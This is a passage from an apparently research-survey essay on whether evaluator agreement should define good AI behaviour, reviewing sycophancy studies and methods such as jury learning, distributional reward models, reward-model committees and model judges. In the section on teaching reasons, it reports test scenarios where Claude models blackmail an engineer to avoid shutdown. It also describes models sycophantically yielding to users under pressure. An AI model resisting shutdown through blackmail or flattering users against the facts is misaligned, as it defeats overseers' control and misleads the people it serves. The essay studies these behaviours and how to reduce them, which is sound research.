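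*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes a general analysis of this effect by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026). To a first approximation, optimisation increases sycophancy when the original model's agreeing responses score higher on average than its other responses. A developer could check this before training by scoring a sample of both kinds.

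### How common sycophancy is and what it does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and others in the study, so the figures may not describe the best models of late 2026.

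The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those with the sycophantic chatbot then rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts, the effects were larger, and telling participants whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

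These results reflect intentions people stated immediately afterwards, and some participants in the live chats may have been in the right. The imagined conflicts are clearer, because Reddit readers had already judged that the person was in the wrong. The participants preferred a response that contradicted the readers' verdict, so the two groups of evaluators disagreed. Someone who thinks agreement makes advice correct has to say which group counts. Rawls would exclude the participants in the live chats because they had something to gain from the verdict, but chatbot companies collect thumbs-up ratings from people in that same position.

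### Everyone's approval without a consensus

Vishwarupe and colleagues use "sycophantic consensus" for a model's learned tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user states a debatable view and then insists on it without giving a new reason, whatever the model replies. In one, a user says she plans to put her whole emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency, then tells the model to stop being cautious and confirm the plan.

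Three annotators from outside the research team judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to all 198 conversations and GPT-4o's replies to 100 of them.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that rested on a reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |

The remaining changes were mixed. The researchers also scored each conversation from 0 to 1 on whether the model acknowledged other views, pointed out the disagreement, and either gave reasons for holding its position or changed it for good reasons. Claude averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o averaged 0.14. Both models did best on factual disputes and worst on personal relationships, where answers are harder to check.

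The study is small, and its design makes the models look worse in some respects. The users never offered new reasons, so a model could make a principled change of position only by thinking of a reason itself. In a third of the conversations the user was broadly right, so moving towards her view might have been an improvement. The annotators also had to count unclear cases as giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the results as illustrative, and they did not test the models before RLHF, so the study can't show that training caused the behaviour.

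Suppose one user says that compulsory voting is authoritarian and another says that democracy depends on it. If a model agrees with each of them, both may give it a thumbs-up. A developer who counted approvals would see a consensus, because the model's answers obscured the users' disagreement. A defender of the constitutive claim therefore needs evaluators to judge the same response to the same question, which users rating their own conversations rarely do.

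### What evaluators would say on reflection

A defender of evaluator consensus can reply that these evaluators were hurried or misled. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes for a passage that most people would need much longer to read, and some of the arguments contained invented evidence. With more time and the true facts, the readers would presumably reject many of the answers they had accepted. The reading task offers some support for this, because its "known" answers had themselves been settled by three to five evaluators with no time limit. On this view, Wen and colleagues showed only that a hasty consensus can differ from a careful one.

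This reply is reasonable, but it replaces actual consensus with idealised consensus and treats the readers' actual verdicts as only evidence of it. The study also did not test this prediction, because each person saw a question only once. We would still have to say which conditions are better. To say that invented statistics misled a reader, we have to know that they were invented, and her approval can't establish that. Careful students would agree that one of the programs was faulty because they would find an input on which it fails.

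Advice about personal conflicts is harder, because nobody can run a test. OpenAI's first account promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but that is still actual approval rather than reflective approval. A man whose chatbot told him he had no reason to apologise to a friend might lose the friend, never hear the other side, and still be content with the advice a year later.

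More time to think may not help him either if he spends it talking to the same chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, eight rounds of conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right. The defender would therefore have to require that idealised evaluators reflect without such help, or only with help from an honest adviser. The evaluators' approval can't determine which advisers are honest, since they might well prefer a flatterer.

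## Trials of methods meant to keep agreement on new cases

Developers cannot consult idealised evaluators, so researchers have tried to make better use of the evaluators they have. Some methods help a reward model predict what its raters would say about a new case. Others change whose judgements the model learns from, or what a system does when people disagree. Most trials used new examples of a familiar kind, and only a few used different data or situations.

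### Predicting each rater separately

A model trained on majority labels doesn't learn what the outvoted raters thought, so it can't predict their reactions to anything new. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead built a model that predicts how toxic each rater in a dataset would find an online comment. It combines information about the comment, the rater and the rater's groups, such as gender, race and politics, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will enjoy.

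A developer then sets the makeup of a twelve-seat jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages.

The researchers tested the model on 5,000 comments not in its training data. Its predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

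The ordinary classifier was bound to do worse on this measure, because it gives each comment one score and raters disagree. But jury learning also predicted the average verdict of ten raters better, with an error of 0.27 compared with the classifier's 0.41. These tests used new comments, judged by raters whose labels were already in the training data. Jury learning can't include a bank loan officer on a jury unless the dataset already contains labels from one.

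Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. The 16 moderators whose choices they analysed gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had among the dataset's raters, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The 14% figure measures how much the choice of jurors affects the classifications, but it doesn't show how much they improved.

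### Scores that show a split

An ordinary reward model is about as confident on pairs that divide raters as on pairs that unite them. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this by having the model predict an average score for each response and how widely raters' scores would spread around it. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

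where μ is a response's average score, σ is the spread of the score gap between raters, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the frank response to the bakery plan averages one point more than the gentle one. About 98% of raters would prefer it if σ is 0.5, but only 69% if σ is 2.

One model was tested on telling a pair of responses that sharply divided raters from a pair on which they agreed. It was right 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A second model, which predicts what share of raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. The new models were no better than ordinary ones at predicting which response raters preferred, and the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs.

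In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a model that refines random noise step by step into a possible score. Repeating this 32 times yields a distribution that can have several peaks. It can therefore represent two opposed camps, such as raters who give a response either 0 or 4, which a single average and spread can't describe.

They compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The typical distance between the two was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a method that predicted the same distribution for every response. For ratings of correctness, the new model did better on this measure but slightly worse on two others. A predicted split between raters is only a weak sign of a real one, because the model predicted separate groups of scores for 63% of the responses that had polarised raters on helpfulness, but also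 for 38% of those on which raters nearly agreed.

These models also define disagreement differently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models disagreement about how much better one response is, but only among raters who agree on which one is better. It would not capture a split between people who want frank feedback and people who want gentle feedback.

### A committee of reward models

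Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of them. For any two responses, the share of models that prefer one should match the share of raters who do. If 73% of raters prefer the frank response, a set of four models in which three prefer it comes close, at 75%. Each reward model then trains its own policy. The system can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to its support.

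Halpern and colleagues prove that the committee can be small, because the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are. They also prove that a developer can remove models with extreme views without losing much accuracy. In their experiments, the committees matched how raters were split better than any single fixed ranking could.

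The members of the committee may not match real groups of people, because many different groups could produce the same pooled votes. The guarantee also covers only responses that the original policy would generate. Training each policy against its own reward model moves it away from those responses, which is when overoptimisation tends to begin.

### Adjusting for the strength of agreement

A cheaper remedy keeps one score per response but demands a wider gap where people probably agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model judge every training pair ten times. If k of the ten judgements favoured one response, they set a margin of

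$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}$$

and trained the reward model to put the preferred response further ahead when the margin was larger. A nine-to-one vote gives a margin of 0.8, and an even split gives 0.

This trial tested the model on 50 pairs from two datasets outside the training data. The correlation between its predictions and people's judgements rose from 0.38 to 0.49, but nearly all of the gain came from the 25 pairs from PRISM. The human benchmark was also weak, since three annotators estimated how ten people would vote on each pair. The result is encouraging but could easily change in a larger test.

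Other researchers set the margins differently. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2026) adjusts them automatically during training and reports improvements of 2.95% on general tests and 4.85% on role-playing, where tastes differ more. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. These supply some of the information about strength that ordinary comparisons leave out.

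### Training only on shared judgements

Developers can also discard the pairs of answers on which evaluators disagree. In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) had GPT-4o write two good answers to each of 10,000 open-ended prompts and had two reward models choose between them. The reward models chose the same answer in 63% of the pairs. Yin and Shi call these shared choices consensus preferences and the rest individual preferences.

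They then trained small chatbots on different sets of labels and compared their answers with those of earlier GPT-4 models.

| Training labels | Pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both reward models agree | about 6,000 | 55.9% |
| One reward model, reduced set | about 6,000 | 52.0% or 52.1% |
| One reward model, full set | 10,000 | 54.7% or 56.4% |
| Agreed labels, with random labels on disputed pairs | 10,000 | 54.6% |

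The chatbot learned more per pair from labels on which both reward models agreed. On the disputed pairs, one model's labels were hardly more useful than random ones, though the other's helped a little. Requiring a third and then a fourth judge to agree cut the data to about 4,000 and then 3,000 pairs, and performance fell, probably because too few examples remained.

"Consensus" here means that two reward models agree. Another language model judged the test answers, so people neither labelled the training data nor judged the results. The test prompts were new, but the experiment shows only that agreement between two models is an efficient guide to which answers a third will rate highly. Discarding pairs on which the models disagree can also remove real dissent, as can filtering out inconsistent raters.

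### Features that carry over to new data

Reward models lose accuracy on new data partly because they rely on features peculiar to their training set. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury train a reward model to predict preferences on data that people have labelled, while also making its internal representations of that data resemble those of the new data. This method requires examples of the new kind of data but no preference labels for them, whereas representation anchoring doesn't require the examples either.

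Wu and Choudhury tested the method on four kinds of change.

| Change | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| To another language | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| From clean to noisy data | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| From a few examples to the full range | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| From simple to complex tasks (correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 |

This is better evidence about new cases than a test on held-out pairs from one dataset, although most of the gains are modest. The method assumes that people apply the same standard to both kinds of data. This assumption is reasonable for translated text, but risky if one set of business plans comes from a forum that values bluntness and the other from a place where blunt criticism is an insult. The model would need to detect that difference, but the training encourages it to ignore such differences.

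### Teaching reasons and principles

Examples of good behaviour may not show a model why the behaviour was good. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers think this model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such a setting. If they are right, this is a direct case of learned preferences failing in an unfamiliar situation.

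Examples that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. A dataset in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas did equally well with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like cases had not improved results on such audits.

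The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

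These are some of the strongest results on new cases, because giving advice in a chat differs greatly from acting alone under pressure. But Kutasov and colleagues mainly experimented on older, mid-sized or small Claude models, and acknowledge that their tests could miss other misbehaviour. The standard came from a written constitution, not from evaluators' agreement. The method can extend that standard to new situations but can't show that a community would endorse the standard.

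OpenAI had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents meant to encourage either aligned or misaligned behaviour. The two sets of documents led to similar scores on realistic chat and agent tests. Some effects appeared in situations close to those in the misaligned documents, but they tended to vanish after the model's later training in reasoning. This does not refute Anthropic's result with ethical advice, because the documents and the model were different, but it shows that training on documents about good behaviour is not always enough.

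Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt fits that description. Their advice dataset shows that wider transfer is possible, but Lindsey's statement, seven months later, suggests that Anthropic had not learned to produce it reliably.

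### Widening the community or improving its judgement

Better transfer to new cases does not help people whose views are missing from the training data. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that identifies groups of people who vote alike. The organisers built a constitution from statements with broad support across those groups.

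About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test than the other model and was about as good at language and maths.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had just over 1,000 people from several countries rank possible responses to questions about values and explain their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the written rules for its models, and found that the two mostly agreed. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, then adopted some, postponed some and rejected others.

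Both exercises changed whose views influenced the rules, although the companies still made the final decisions. Neither directly tested whether agreement on rules leads to agreement about new responses. To test this, a company could bring the participants back, show them the trained model's answers to requests they had never discussed, and ask whether the answers followed the rules as the participants had meant them.

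Another option is to let the same evaluators compare reasons. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctorates independently ranked AI-written research reports, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. This is a small step from actual towards idealised consensus, but without an answer key, no one can tell how often annotators changed their rankings because of a real error and how often they deferred to the most persuasive person. The researchers discarded cases that stayed in dispute, so a model can't learn to recognise such cases from the finished dataset.

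### Model judges

Another model can judge every response that a policy generates during training, which people can't do. On average, model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Yin and Shi report that their two judges matched human preferences 67.9% and 69.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator.

Such averages don't show that model judges tend to pick a winner where people disagree. When one response complied with a disputed request and the other refused, Zhang and colleagues' judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that answered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked the user a clarifying question. Training against this judge could therefore teach a model to stop asking clarifying questions.

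Developers often check one model judge by adding others. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three models from other developers relabel 2,400 responses. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. This shows that the labels did not depend much on one model's quirks, but if the models often made the same mistakes, their agreement does not show that the labels were correct.

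Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. In 2026, Taubenfeld and colleagues got similar advice from ten families of models, which fits this pattern.

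Models may also share a preference for AI-written work. Epoch AI, a research group, tried recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). A reward model that learned from such judges could penalise a better response because a person wrote it.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a safeguard for cases where two model judges rate a response very differently. Training replaces that response's reward with the average reward for the other responses to the same prompt, so the response has no effect on the policy. This limits the damage when only one judge makes an error, but not when both make the same error, because they then agree.

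### Referring unfamiliar cases to people

A system could also leave some cases to people, if it could identify which ones. Wang and colleagues drew scores repeatedly from their model, measured how often the lower-rated response scored higher, and set aside the least certain 30% of decisions. On a public test of helpfulness, accuracy on the remaining decisions was 88.1%, up from 80.8%. Gains across the four parts of that test ranged from 4.6 to 7.3 points. On five tests with known answers, the average gain was 2.8 points.

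The helpfulness figures imply that the model was right on about 64% of the cases it set aside, so a developer would send people many cases that the model would have judged correctly. A more serious problem is that a model can be confident about unfamiliar cases. For example, a reward model that relies on length may be very confident about a long, useless response of a kind that was not in its training data.

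Developers can check for some gaps before they use a reward model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measures how well the training comparisons connect to the comparisons the model will face. The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The measure helped explain differences in accuracy that the size of the models' score gaps could not. However, it describes whole datasets and requires a sample of the new requests, so it would not flag a single strange request as it arrived.

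Another way to use people's time well is to send them cases on which reward models disagree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) ranks reward models using only pairs of responses that the models score very differently. Using five such pairs for every two models produced nearly the same ranking as using 100. Other language models judged the pairs in that study, but a developer could ask people instead.

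*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists three signs that a system should ask a question or present several views before it answers: a conflict between aims such as helpfulness and safety, disagreement among the people affected by the decision, and missing information that would change the right response. In one example, a hospital compliance officer wants a quick briefing for the board about a contractor who may have leaked a spreadsheet. The assistant should first find out whether anyone has authorised the briefing and whether patients' data got out.

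Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts with such warning signs and tested four models on them. The models handled the problem properly in only 13.7% of responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The prompts are few and artificial, and the researchers present the test as a demonstration. The results give some reason to doubt that current models would refer the right cases without further training.

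All of these trials stop before a person decides a referred case, so they can't show that referral leads to better decisions. That person may be as hurried as the original raters or may never have considered the question. Written reasons, like those in a legal precedent, would at least help whoever decides the next similar case.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | Better prediction of a consensus | Change in whose consensus counts | Help where there is no consensus | New cases in the trials |
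|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Yes | Yes, through the choice of jurors | Shows the split, but the jury still decides | New comments, known raters |
| Distributions and committees | Little | No | Yes, by showing or preserving the split | Mostly familiar kinds of data |
| Margins | Perhaps | No | Lower confidence | 50 pairs from two new datasets |
| Shared judgements only | Only among models | Yes, if models replace people | No | New prompts, judged by a model |
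| Domain-invariant features | Yes | No | No | New languages, noisy data and harder tasks |
| Reasons and principles | Not tested | Yes, towards the authors of the principles | Only if the principles address the case | Very different situations |
| Public input | Not tested | Yes | Some, if people can agree on rules | No direct test |
| Discussion among evaluators | Not tested | No | Resolves some disputes | The same cases, judged again |
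| Model judges | About as good as one person | Yes, towards the models' tastes | No | Varied tests, with shared errors |
| Referral to people | Yes, on the cases the model keeps | Depends on who decides | Yes, if the person may leave the question open | Public tests, without the human decision |

The assistant that speaks as a man's late mother may need several of these methods. Better prediction of doctors' verdicts would help with its advice about his heart medication. When he asks whether she forgives him, a better predictor might only become more confident in whatever its raters happened to like, while a model that predicts disagreement among raters could help the assistant treat the question as open. A jury of bereaved people would give more weight to those who know how such a message can affect someone, but the developer would have to decide which bereaved people to include.
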